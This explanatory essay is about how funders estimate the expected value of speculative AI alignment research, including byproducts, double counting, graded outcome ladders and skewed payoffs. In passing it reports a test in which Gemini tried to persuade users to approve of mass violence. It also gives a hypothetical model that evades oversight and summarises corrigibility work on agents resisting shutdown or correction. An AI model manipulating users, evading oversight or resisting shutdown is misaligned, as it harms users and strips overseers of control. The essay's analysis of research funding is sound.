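# Counting byproducts in expected-value estimates of speculative alignment research

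## What the estimate covers and what counts as a byproduct

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Some of its projects are moonshots, which have a small chance of a very large success, such as proving that a certain design will always let its operators switch it off. Most moonshots fail to reach their goal, but they may still produce software, a useful idea or a few people who have learned to do the work. These are byproducts, meaning anything of value a project produces besides its main goal. A funder deciding whether to support a moonshot must weigh both the goal and the byproducts, usually by estimating the project's expected value.

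### Expected value and the two-outcome estimate

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value. Cold Takes' short explainer *expected value* uses the example of a scratch-off lottery ticket with an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 15% chance of being worth $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance (one in a million) of $100,000. The products are $0, 15 cents, 50 cents and 10 cents, so a fair price is about 75 cents.

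Evaluators of speculative research commonly consider only two outcomes. The project succeeds with probability *p* and yields a value *V*, or it fails and yields nothing, so its expected value is *p* × *V*. They often derive *p* from a chain of steps. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* describes a procedure in which the evaluator follows an intervention's pathway to impact, estimates the chance of success at each step and then estimates how large the success would be.

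Expected-value reasoning can justify funding projects that will probably fail. *Hits-Based Giving*, an account of how the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving picks grants, compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so the expected value of each is 500 deaths prevented. In 2016 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail", provided the expected value was high enough.

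A two-outcome estimate assigns zero to anything short of full success, so a project that completes every step but the last counts the same as one that never started. Sometimes zero is correct. *Expected value theory*, an introductory text, gives the example of a drug that adds a year of healthy life in 60% of cases and has no effect in the rest, for an expected value of 0.6 years. But if we count only the lottery ticket's jackpot, its estimated value drops from 75 cents to 10, because the small prizes made up most of the value. The lottery example shows how much a two-outcome estimate can leave out, but not that speculative research follows the same pattern, since research projects have no published odds.

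In practice, Coefficient Giving expects a range of outcomes from its grants. Its funding for gene drives against malaria, for instance, has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives, and a strict two-outcome estimate leaves out that progress. The funder approximates the range by looking at a best case and a worst case, and it favours projects where even partial success could be highly valuable. However, byproducts mostly fall between those two cases.

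### Four kinds of byproduct

Tools are software, datasets and tests that other people can use. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, built a test of whether a language model will try to persuade people of harmful views. According to Founders Pledge, which advises donors, the test showed that Google's model Gemini would try to persuade users to approve of mass violence, although it refused when someone asked for this outright. Once Google learned of the result, it wrote manipulation tests of its own, and the share of such requests that Gemini went along with fell by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge uses this example to support a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, so it is not a neutral source. There is also no sign that the test was a byproduct of a failed speculative project, but the example does suggest how valuable a tool can be when a developer acts on it.

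Concepts are terms, distinctions and statements of a problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, introduced one in a paper on "corrigibility". In MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a corrigible AI system is one that goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist being switched off or having its preferences changed. The paper analysed utility functions, the numerical scores that an agent tries to maximise. The goal was a function that would make an agent shut down when someone pressed a button, give it no reason to block the button or cause the press itself, and carry the same behaviour into any new subsystem the agent created. No proposal was shown to meet all the requirements, but the idea is still in use. Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models forbid actions that "clearly and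 substantially undermine" Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI. This is close to what MIRI wanted, although the similarity doesn't establish that one came from the other.

Trained researchers are people who come out of a project able to do work they could not do before. For example, when Open Philanthropy explained a 2016 grant to MIRI, it credited the institute with having inspired, assisted or incubated other researchers who seemed to be doing useful work. It also thought that more funding might increase the supply of technical people interested in AI risk. This was the funder's impression, given without a count of the researchers.

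A negative result is evidence that an approach does not work. The corrigibility paper also produced one, since its candidate utility functions fell short, and later theorems about the shutdown problem build on it and can guide the search for a better design. The result was fairly weak, because the fact that nobody has yet shown that these proposals work is far from a proof that no proposal can. A commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay from the alignment company Conjecture, gave a strong example from mathematics, the proof that the general fifth-degree polynomial has no solution in radicals. The commenter argued that such a proof is valuable because people can then stop working on the problem and do something else.

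### What would have happened anyway

A byproduct counts only for what it adds compared with a world in which the project never ran. If another group would have released an equivalent tool a year later, the project contributed one year of earlier use. This contribution is hard to judge in the Gemini case. Founders Pledge also reports that Google is the only major laboratory to track persuasion and manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework. A company with that interest might have written its own evaluations eventually, in which case FAR.AI should get credit only for making the improvement happen sooner and for finding that particular failure.

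The correction can make the entry for trained researchers negative if they were recruited away from places where they would have done more good. Open Philanthropy considered this possibility for MIRI and judged that the institute generally did not draw people away from places, such as top AI laboratories, where they would probably do more good.

Some recent forecasting work includes the baseline. *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* covers 18 public AI safety proposals that were open on 31 July 2026, and considers three donation amounts for each: nothing, a partial amount and the full amount. The forecast for "nothing" is the baseline, and the effect of a donation is the difference from it. For one project, FutureSearch's *ai safety grant donor forecasts* counts only outside action explicitly based on work produced after August 2026. This excludes a preprint from June, so new donations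 aren't credited for earlier work.

"Baseline" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compares its programmes for machine learning professionals with "baseline" programmes such as paying a talented research scientist or PhD student directly. That comparison helps to decide where money has the most effect, but it does not show whether the people in the programmes would have done the same research without them.

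Byproducts also have to be measured in the same unit as the main goal, or the two can't be added. The unit here is the point, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of an AI catastrophe. The forum post *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* uses a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million probability of existential risk. If the catastrophe is existential, a point is 100 microdooms. A commenter on the post argued that such units are practical because people who disagree by twenty orders of magnitude about how many people the future will hold can still compare projects by the risk they remove.

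Much of the guesswork is in converting research output into points. The Center for AI Safety counts output in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), and adding QARYs to points requires an estimate of how much risk a year of research removes. One of the models in *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* gives a rate of sorts, 49 microdooms averted per additional career, or about half a point. Its author calls the models "extremely naive and simple", and the result is very sensitive to the current size of the workforce.

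### A running example

Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of a success worth 40 points, meaning it would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. The two-outcome estimate is 0.05 × 40 = 2.0 points. A hopeful evaluator thinks this undervalues the project and adds three byproducts.

| Entry (illustrative figures) | Points |
|---|---|
| Main goal: 5% × 40 | 2.0 |
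| Tools | 1.0 |
| Concepts | 0.5 |
| Trained researchers | 1.5 |
| Total as reported | 5.0 |

All of these numbers are invented, and the total of 5.0 is wrong in several ways that the theory sections below correct. But the higher total can change a funding decision. The project costs $5 million per point at 2.0 points and $2 million per point at 5.0. Any funder whose limit lies between those prices would reject the project on the first estimate and fund it on the second.

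Real evidence for entries like these comes from several sources, none of which gives a value in points directly. Case histories of past agendas and grants are a good record of what a project left, but weak evidence of what would have happened without it. Cost-benefit studies of research programmes in other fields have measured benefits, but not benefits to AI safety. Other sources are explicit models, including those of the Center for AI Safety and the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts, and expert judgements. The forecasts at least concern things an outsider can check. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* defines the outcome for Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, as a frontier laboratory or a government AI safety institute documenting the use of those tools in an official model evaluation. Citations and social media attention don't qualify. A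 forecast of that event gives the probability that somebody uses the tool, but not how much safer anyone is as a result.

### Too little and too much

An evaluator who ignores byproducts will undervalue moonshots, and the error is worst in a field where no approach looks likely to work. Conjecture's essay describes alignment as such a field. Its author would not bet on any current proposal, yet he reviewed seven research programmes, stated his doubts about each, and wanted more work on all of them for the tools and ideas they might yield. With *p* close to zero for every programme, the two-outcome estimate barely distinguishes between them and justifies none unless the value of success is enormous. The essay's historical examples include computer science, which grew out of a dispute over the foundations of mathematics.

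Historical examples of this sort are a biased sample, because people remember the bad ideas that led somewhere. One commenter replied that plenty of garbage had presumably looked like garbage from the start. A more useful objection in the same discussion was that an idea has to help solve alignment, not just be useful for something. In the running example, a beautiful piece of mathematics that never lowers the risk of catastrophe is worth zero points.

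Counting byproducts too loosely inflates the estimate. Nearly every project trains somebody and leaves some idea behind, so it can claim a few points for byproducts. In the running example, the hopeful evaluator would still report 3.0 points if the project had no chance of success, which is more than the main goal was worth when the project had a chance of reaching it. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* warns that model error and missing factors can make explicit estimates overoptimistic, and Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than not.

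Byproducts were a good part of the reason for Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors reviewed five of MIRI's recent papers and results, and outside academics reviewed most of them too. Open Philanthropy concluded that the research agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with the alternatives, and that the output resembled one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. It still recommended $500,000, partly because it doubted its own review and hoped the research would improve. Its other reasons included the supply of researchers, the diversity of approaches and MIRI's early work in spelling out the alignment problem. It also listed a harmful side effect as a reason against the grant. In its view, MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

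None of this makes the grant a mistake. But the funder didn't put numbers on the byproducts, and it said it could have defended any grant from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Numbers would have narrowed that range only if each entry stood for a separate benefit. The hopeful evaluator may have counted some of the same benefit twice, in the 1.0 for tools and the 1.5 for the people who built them.

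## How one byproduct gets counted twice

If the researchers in the running example use the project's tools for some of their later work, the hopeful evaluator may have counted the value of that work in both entries. This is double counting, or adding the same benefit to a total more than once, under different names or at different stages.

People who evaluate public spending have the same problem. The magazine Prospect calls double counting "surprisingly difficult to avoid" in cost-benefit analysis, which adds up and compares the gains and losses from a project such as a road. The closest guide for speculative research is a framework for valuing large scientific facilities such as particle accelerators. *The Evaluation of Research Infrastructures* (Florio and Sirtori, 2014) reviewed the benefits that earlier studies had claimed for such facilities and concluded that most, as those studies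 valued them, fitted cost-benefit theory only partly or not at all. Alignment research spends its money mainly on people and would fall outside the paper's definition of a research infrastructure, but the same accounting rules apply.

### A tool used inside the project

The 5% chance of success is for a project that builds its tool and then uses it. Suppose the team would have only a 4% chance without the tool. The tool then adds one percentage point, worth 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 points, and the 2.0 points for the main goal already include that 0.4. If the evaluator's 1.0 for tools also includes it, the total is 0.4 too high.

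This mistake is easy to make because the team's own use of a tool is the best evidence that it works, while outside users are still hypothetical. But only the outside use is a byproduct. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) tells applicants who combine several linked projects to analyse each one separately if each has "independent utility", meaning that it would be useful without the others. A dataset that any laboratory could download would pass that test, but a script that only runs the team's own experiment would not, so the script's whole value is in the 5%.

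Skills work in the same way. When a laboratory's staff learn on the job, they make the laboratory more productive, so its results already reflect what they learned. Florio and Sirtori count an extra benefit only once someone leaves, and they measure it as how much more that person earns than they would have without the experience. For a moonshot, researchers' skills become a byproduct when the researchers start working on something else. Earnings would be a poor measure of that byproduct, though, because a researcher who moves to a well-paid job in advertising has gained from the training but does not reduce the risk of catastrophe.

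### An output and its effect

Prospect gives a famous example from transport. A new railway makes journeys to a town faster, and land in the town becomes more valuable. The railway's supporters may count either the faster journeys or the rise in land value as a benefit, but not both, since buyers pay more for the land because they expect to save time.

Research has longer chains of this sort. Suppose a paper describes a test for dangerous behaviour, and a developer adopts the test and uses it to catch a fault before releasing a model. An evaluator might give 0.3 points each to the paper, the adoption of the test and the caught fault. But here the paper lowers the risk only because the developer adopts the test, and the test lowers it only because it catches the fault, so the whole chain is worth 0.3 points, not 0.9.

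Early steps, such as papers and downloads, are evidence about how likely the last step is, so an evaluator can use them to set that probability without giving them a value of their own. They are tempting to include in the total because they are easy to count, whereas an avoided accident leaves no record.

Florio and Sirtori make a similar correction for "social capital", the contacts and trust that scientists build by working together. Earlier studies listed it as a separate benefit, but Florio and Sirtori argue that it matters only if it makes scientists more productive, in which case it should show up in the knowledge they produce. The same applies to crediting an alignment project with both a stronger research community and the research that community went on to do.

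One output can still have two separate effects. If the paper also persuades a student to take up alignment research, the student's work counts in addition to the fault the developer caught. To check for overlap, an estimator can write down, for each entry, who would do what differently and how that would lower the risk. Two entries overlap if they lead to the same event. The running example has no separate entries for papers or their adoption, so no entry needs to be removed.

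### Researchers and the tools they use

Suppose a researcher who trained on the project joins an AI company and uses the project's tool to discover that a model can evade oversight. An evaluator who values tools by the discoveries people make with them will count this discovery under tools. If the same evaluator values researchers by their later discoveries, they will count it under researchers too. Each entry looks reasonable because the discovery needed both the tool and the researcher.

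In the running example, both entries include the same 0.2 points of later work, so 0.2 has to be subtracted from one of them. Here it is subtracted from the tools entry, but the total would be the same either way. The choice would matter if the funder could pay for the training without the tool, because the funder would then need to know what each achieves without the other.

The same question arises on a larger scale with scientific papers, since each one draws on many earlier ones. Florio and Sirtori did not want to credit a facility with every later paper that cites its results, because many of those papers would have existed anyway. As a shortcut, they divide the value of a citing paper by its number of references, so each source cited in a paper with 40 references gets one fortieth of that paper's value. This stops the total from growing without limit, but it treats a method that made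 the paper possible the same as a citation added out of politeness. It also leaves nothing for the new paper's own authors if every source gets its share.

### Byproducts added to a success

The 40 points for success are the total difference in risk between a world where the project succeeded and one where it never ran, so they already include any reduction that comes from the project's tools, concepts and researchers. The hopeful evaluator added these byproducts whether or not the project succeeded, and so counted them twice in the 5% of cases where it did.

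After the other overlaps are removed, the running example has 2.0 points of byproducts. This mistake adds 5% of that, or 0.1 points. The error is small only because success is unlikely. With the same byproducts and an even chance of success, it would be 1.0 point.

The evaluator could instead have defined the 40 points as the value of the main goal alone. They should then add something for byproducts in the success case, but not necessarily 2.0, because a project that solves most of the problem may leave little risk for its tools to remove. Either definition works if the evaluator sticks to it, but a total that includes byproducts is harder to misuse.

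### Wages and the labour they pay for

The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, its manual for appraising public spending, counts construction workers' wages as capital costs and the wages of people who run a service as operating costs. Florio and Sirtori object to the way earlier studies of research facilities often counted the salaries of newly created jobs as a benefit. They argue that the employment of scientists is "a project cost, and not a benefit". The scientists could have done other work, and their wages roughly measure what that work would have been worth.

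The years that staff spend on a project shouldn't be counted as a benefit, because they are what the $10 million buys, and the values for the main goal, tools and concepts already include what the staff produce in them. An alignment evaluator is unlikely to list salaries as a benefit, but might well list research years, reasoning that the field needs more people working on alignment and that the project's staff years are therefore valuable in themselves. Applying a unit such as the QARY to a project's own staff makes this mistake easy. The hopeful evaluator's 1.5 for trained researchers includes 0.4 points for their labour on the project itself, which has to be subtracted, while the value of what they do afterwards can stay.

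Wages can legitimately be counted as both a cost and a benefit. Knowledge has no market price, so Florio and Sirtori value a scientific paper at the cost of the scientists' time. The wages then cancel, and any net gain has to come from elsewhere, such as citations and the later work of other scientists. This method assumes that a paper is worth what it cost to write, which overvalues bad papers. It also requires both sides to be in money. In the running example, costs are in dollars and benefits are in points, so counting labour as a benefit would not cancel the wages and would make the project look cheaper per point.

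A related mistake is to count the economic activity that spending itself generates as a benefit. Public spending raises some people's incomes, and when they spend more, other people's incomes rise too. The UK government tells its officials not to count these "Keynesian multipliers" as benefits when they compare options, because almost any spending produces them, whatever its social value. Cerruti and Pepin-Hall (2026) think the manual should describe multipliers in more detail, and they warn against applying them inappropriately. As a hypothetical example, if every dollar spent counts as $1.50 of benefit, a $10 million project shows a net gain of $5 million, and a $20 million project that achieves the same thing shows a net gain of $10 million.

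In alignment research, further funding is more likely to be counted twice. A project may claim as a byproduct that it attracted another $5 million to the field. Because a grant only transfers money from the payer to the recipient, the benefit is what the new money achieves minus what it would have achieved elsewhere. If the evaluator has already counted the research this money paid for, the funding adds no further benefit to the estimate.

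### When the parts do not add up

Removing duplicates one at a time works if the evaluator can find them all. More generally, a list of separately valued items can give the wrong total because the value of one item often depends on which others are present.

Two items are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful. Suppose a project releases two tests that mostly catch the same faults. Each would be worth 1.0 point on its own, but together they are worth only 1.2. An evaluator who values each test separately and adds the results gets 2.0 instead of 1.2.

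Complements cause the opposite error, because adding their separate values gives too low a total. Suppose a hard-to-use tool is worth 0.1 points without anyone who understands it, and a trained researcher is worth 0.3 points without the tool. Together they are worth 1.0 points, but their separate values add up to only 0.4.

Both errors change direction if the evaluator instead measures how much value would be lost by removing each item from the full set. Removing either of the similar tests loses only 0.2 points, so the two losses add up to 0.4, far below the true 1.2. Removing the tool loses 0.7 and removing the researcher loses 0.9, for a sum of 1.6 instead of 1.0. This is how the researcher's discovery came to be counted in both entries earlier.

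| Illustrative pair, in points | Each valued alone, then added | Each valued by its removal, then added | True value together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar tests | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.2 |
| A tool and a person who can use it | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | 1.0 |

An evaluator can't assume that an item-by-item list of byproducts overestimates their total value. A team that produces a tool and trains the only people who can use it may be worth much more than the total from a cautious list.

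To get the right total, the evaluator values the first item alone and then adds only the extra value the second brings once the first is there. For the similar tests, this gives 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2. For the tool and the researcher, it gives 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, or 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 in the other order. The order affects each item's share but not the total.

### Several organisations claiming one result

Double counting also happens between estimates that each count everything only once. Joey Savoie's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) retells a story from the book *Epic Measures* about the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Separate groups there estimated the deaths from different diseases, each using its own methods. A staff member added up the figures for the four leading causes of death in one low-income country and found that they exceeded the country's total deaths.

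Savoie thinks organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, could make the same mistake. In his example, four organisations each spend $500 on work that leads the same person to make a single $1,000 donation. Each reports that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

All four reports can be correct. If the donor would have given nothing had any one of the organisations not acted, then each made a difference of $1,000, given what the others did. The mistake is to add the four differences together. Their joint effect is also $1,000, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if none of the four had acted.

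The deaths were easier to check than research would be, because a country's total deaths are known, while nobody knows how many points of risk the whole field has removed. Joey Savoie recommends that organisations publish their methods and make them more alike, and that outsiders evaluate them independently. When the overlap is inside one estimate, its author can delete it without any of these measures.

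A funder needs to know what will happen without its money. Suppose one group needs $6 million to build a tool, another needs $6 million to get developers to use it, and the result is worth $10 million to the funder but requires both. If the tool will exist anyway, paying the second group gets the funder $10 million of value for $6 million. If neither group will go ahead without the funder, that value would cost $12 million, and the funder should decline.

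The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides the credit so that the shares add up to the joint result. Each participant's share is the average of what they add across every order in which the participants could have joined. Here each group would get $5 million of credit. That figure is sensible for a public report, but it can mislead a funder because it makes the second group look like a bad investment at $6 million even when the tool already exists.

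The opposite problem arises when either of two groups would have produced the result alone. Removing one group then changes little except the date, so neither seems to have achieved much. The U.S. Department of Transportation avoids this by forbidding grant applicants to assume that the same bridge would be replaced later without the grant. It wants to know whether the bridge is worth replacing at all, not whether to replace it sooner. A research funder usually wants to know what its own money changes, so the tool a rival would have built later belongs in its comparison.

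### One total for each outcome

Within a single estimate, the evaluator can avoid double counting by dividing the future into states, exactly one of which will happen, and giving each state one total value. The evaluator then doesn't have to divide credit between byproducts. A state's value is how much lower the probability of catastrophe is in that state than it would have been if the project had never run. The evaluator multiplies each state's value by the probability of that state and adds up the results, as with the lottery ticket.

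The expected value of a sum always equals the sum of the expected values, even when the items are correlated, but this doesn't justify adding the values of the two similar tests. The rule applies only to quantities that add up, and the two tests together are not worth 2.0 points in any state, so no choice of probabilities can make 2.0 the right value for the pair.

The rule prevents evaluators from adding byproducts to the value of a success that already includes them. It helps less with the other overlaps, because an evaluator will probably still estimate the total for a failed project by listing what the project would leave behind. But each item on that list now has to add something to a single figure for a single world, which makes duplicates easier to notice.

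The running example needs two states, full success and everything else. The deductions from the earlier steps give the total for the second.

| Entry (illustrative figures) | As reported | Deduction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 1.0 | 0.4 for use inside the project, 0.2 for later work also listed under researchers | 0.4 |
| Concepts | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Trained researchers | 1.5 | 0.4 for labour inside the project | 1.1 |
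| All byproducts | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Byproducts, counted only without full success | 3.0 | 95% × 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Main goal: 5% × 40 | 2.0 | none | 2.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The expected value is therefore 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 2.0 = 3.9 points. The deductions, like the entries, are invented, and a project whose tools mostly serve outsiders would lose less. The correction raises the price from $2 million to about $2.6 million per point, so a funder with a limit of $2.3 million per point would have accepted the project at 5.0 points but would now turn it down. A funder with a limit of $3 million would still accept it, but would have refused it under the two-outcome estimate, which puts the price at $5 million per point.

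The corrected estimate still gives every failed project the same 2.0 points, whether it collapses in its first month or narrowly misses its goal.

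## Graded outcomes in place of success or failure

An outcome ladder is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, from nothing usable to full success, each with a probability and a total value. An evaluator can use it to give a project that nearly succeeds more credit than one that collapses early.

### Building the ladder

Each rung needs a criterion that an outsider could check on a set date, such as two years after the project ends. An outsider could check whether another group uses the project's software, but not whether the project reduced risk, because nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe. The criterion only determines which rung a project reaches, so the number of points each rung is worth is still a judgement.

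One way to identify intermediate outcomes is to ask what would make the remaining work easier. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls such milestones "waystations". His examples include a new ability to formally verify the safety properties of AI systems, a large advance in understanding what happens inside them, and safe access to AI systems that can do alignment research themselves. These are goals for a whole field, but a $10 million project could aim at a small part of one. Carlsmith adds that it should be clear why reaching a good waystation makes the rest of the path much easier. An evaluator who can't explain this will struggle to justify the value assigned to the outcome.

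The running example has five rungs.

| Rung (illustrative figures) | Criterion | Probability | Total value in points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Independent tests confirm that the method works on every kind of system the team aimed at | 5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Limited method | It passes those tests for a limited class of systems | 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| Reusable byproducts only | No working method, but outsiders use the project's tools or concepts, or its researchers move to other alignment work | 40% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
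| Documented negative result | None of the above, but a published account shows which approach failed and why | 20% | 0 for now | 0 |
| Nothing usable | Anything else | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | | 3.9 |

To prevent overlap, the evaluator puts the project on the highest rung whose criterion it meets. A project that produces a limited method and also releases a popular dataset belongs on the "limited method" rung, and the 9 points include the dataset's value. The negative result counts as zero here because its value comes from the later decisions it changes, which need a separate calculation.

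The total is 3.9 points, the same as the corrected two-state estimate, because the average failure is still worth (0.9 + 1.0) / 0.95 = 2.0 points. Splitting failure into rungs divides up its value without adding to it. If an evaluator's total rises after the split, either the old average was too low or they have counted something twice.

Double counting on a ladder usually comes from confusing the chance of reaching at least a certain rung with the chance of stopping at that rung. People often find the first easier to estimate. Here the chance of at least a limited method is 15%, and the chance of at least reusable byproducts is 55%. These figures include the chances of the higher rungs, so multiplying them by total values gives 0.05 × 40 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.55 × 2.5, or about 4.7 points, which is 0.8 too many.

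An evaluator can use "at least" probabilities by multiplying each one by the increment, the extra value of a rung over the one below. The sum is 0.05 × 31 + 0.15 × 6.5 + 0.55 × 2.5 = 3.9. Either method is correct, but total values are safer because an increment can't be interpreted without the rung below it, and a reader may mistake it for a total.

An outcome can also have negative value. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, though well-intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If 5 of the 25 percentage points for "nothing usable" belonged to a harmful outcome worth −10 points, the expected value would drop by 0.5, to 3.4. The evaluator would have to check for harm first, because a tool that outsiders use widely would otherwise be counted as a valuable byproduct, even if they were using it to build more dangerous systems.

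### Skewed payoffs

Five rungs are still coarse. "Full success" includes both a method that barely works and one that every developer adopts, so its 40 points should be the average over all such cases, not the value of a typical one. The difference can be large when a few cases are worth far more than the rest.

An alternative is to let the value vary continuously. For speculative research, this usually means assigning some probability to a value of exactly zero, for projects that produce nothing useful, and using a skewed distribution for the others. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Values that come from multiplying many independent factors tend towards this shape. The lognormal covers only positive values, so zero and harmful outcomes need separate treatment.

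A lognormal distribution is defined by its median and by sigma (σ), the standard deviation of its logarithm. Its mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), so when the median is 1, the mean depends only on σ.

| σ | Range containing about two-thirds of outcomes | Mean | Share of total value from the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.22 to 4.5 | 3.1 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.14 to 7.4 | 7.4 | 76% |

The two distributions have the same median and similar middle ranges, but the mean of one is more than twice the mean of the other. An evaluator might not be able to tell from a dozen past projects which distribution fits better.

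Suppose another $10 million project has a 45% chance of being worth nothing, and its value otherwise follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 point. If σ is 1.5, the project's expected value is 0.55 × 3.1, or about 1.7 points, and each point costs $5.9 million. If σ is 2, the expected value is about 4.1 points, and each point costs $2.5 million. A funder who will pay at most $3 million per point would fund the project in the second case but not the first, and nobody has measured σ for alignment research.

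Research on other kinds of innovation gives some idea of what σ might be. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on the returns from inventions and innovations by companies and universities. The top 10% of each sample captured between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Both lognormals in the table fall inside that range. If the returns were exactly lognormal, the ends of the range would correspond to means of about 2 and about 45 times the median, so the data rule out a thin tail but barely narrow the estimate of σ. The data also measure financial returns, which an invention can produce without improving safety.

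The true tail may be even fatter than a lognormal's. In *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2007) found that the value of patented innovations was roughly lognormal overall, but that very large values were more common than a lognormal would predict. Their tail index, which is lower for fatter tails, was around 3 to 5 for patent citations but only about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns. At an index of 1, an outcome ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, so each tenfold increase in size adds as much to the mean as the one before, which makes the mean infinite. An evaluator who used citations to estimate how unequal research outcomes are would therefore have found a much thinner tail than one who used financial returns.

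No project can remove more risk than there is, so the maximum is 10,000 points even if catastrophe is certain. But when the tail is this fat, the mean depends on where the evaluator puts the cap. For a distribution that starts at 1 point and has an index of 1, the mean is about 4.7 if every value above 40 counts as 40, and about 7.9 if the cap is 1,000. An evaluator who uses a continuous distribution should report the cap and σ with the result. A ladder involves the same guess, since just over half of the 3.9 points come from the 5% chance of full success, but there it appears as a single number in the top row.

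Scherer and Harhoff conclude that technology programmes shouldn't be judged harshly for having many failures. They also find that outcomes are so skewed that even a large portfolio of projects keeps much of its variability. A funder therefore can't expect a few years of results to show whether its estimates were right.

### Whether partial progress has partial value

The ladder gives 9 points to a method that works on only some systems. Whether it deserves that many depends on how risk falls as research advances. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses clearing a pile of trash from a backyard as a simple example of smooth progress. The cost of hauling the trash away is roughly proportional to the amount removed, so half the money gets rid of about half the trash. Building a bridge is different, because nobody can use it to cross the river until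 it is finished.

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the second kind of problem. He assumes that a problem has a difficulty *D* and is completely solved once people have spent *D* resources on it, and not at all before. Nobody knows *D*, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough approximation, he spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of *D*, between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y*. The chance that the problem is solved by the time total spending reaches *z* is then log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*), so every doubling of spending adds the same chance of success.

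Suppose a field has spent $100 million on a problem without solving it, and the most a solution could plausibly cost in total is $1 billion. The chance that the next $10 million solves it is log(1.1) / log(10), or about 4%. This is a reasonable first estimate of a moonshot's chance of success when an evaluator knows almost nothing else.

The problem in this model is all or nothing, and the expected return rises smoothly only because the threshold is unknown. A project that falls short hasn't achieved part of the goal, but it does leave whoever continues the work in a better position. That improvement may be worth little, because one sub-question can hold essentially all of the difficulty, as Cotton-Barratt notes. A method for a limited class of systems might have solved every part except that one.

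Returns can also be smooth after the fact if a field consists of many separate problems. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt argues that progress in such a field tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources spent. One of his examples is US drug development, where the number of newly approved drugs has grown roughly linearly while resources have grown exponentially. Each new drug helps its patients whether or not the others work, but it is less clear that alignment is like this. Better tests for deception and better monitoring of AI systems might each lower the risk separately, or they might do nothing until researchers solve the rest of the problem.

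Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are close to the threshold view, though they don't require perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He isn't asking for provable alignment or exact agreement with human values. He thinks that with current techniques, developers aren't on course even to avoid killing everyone. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page on the book's website, argues that getting close may not help, because an AI could behave well 95% of the time today for many reasons that wouldn't lead to a good outcome once it became much more powerful.

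This argument is about partly aligned AI, not partial progress in research. Even if every partly aligned superintelligence would be a disaster, a limited method could still make it more likely that somebody eventually builds one that is aligned well enough. The method would be nearly worthless only if success were so far away that getting closer barely changed the odds.

In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky about a badly run drone company, one character says that effort often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. If the project were to avoid an AI catastrophe, and success were worth 10,000 points, that improvement would be worth 0.04 points.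 The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance to about 47%, which would be worth about 3,200 points.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) develops the same idea mathematically. If a unit of effort always shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same small amount, α, the gain in probability is α × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a good outcome without the effort. The gain is largest when *p* is 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. When *p* is uncertain, the expected gain is α × (*m* × (1 − *m*) − *v*), where *m* is the average of *p* and *v* is its variance. Someone who is sure that *p* is 50% expects a gain of 0.25α. Someone who thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 99% has the same average but expects a gain of only about 0.01α.

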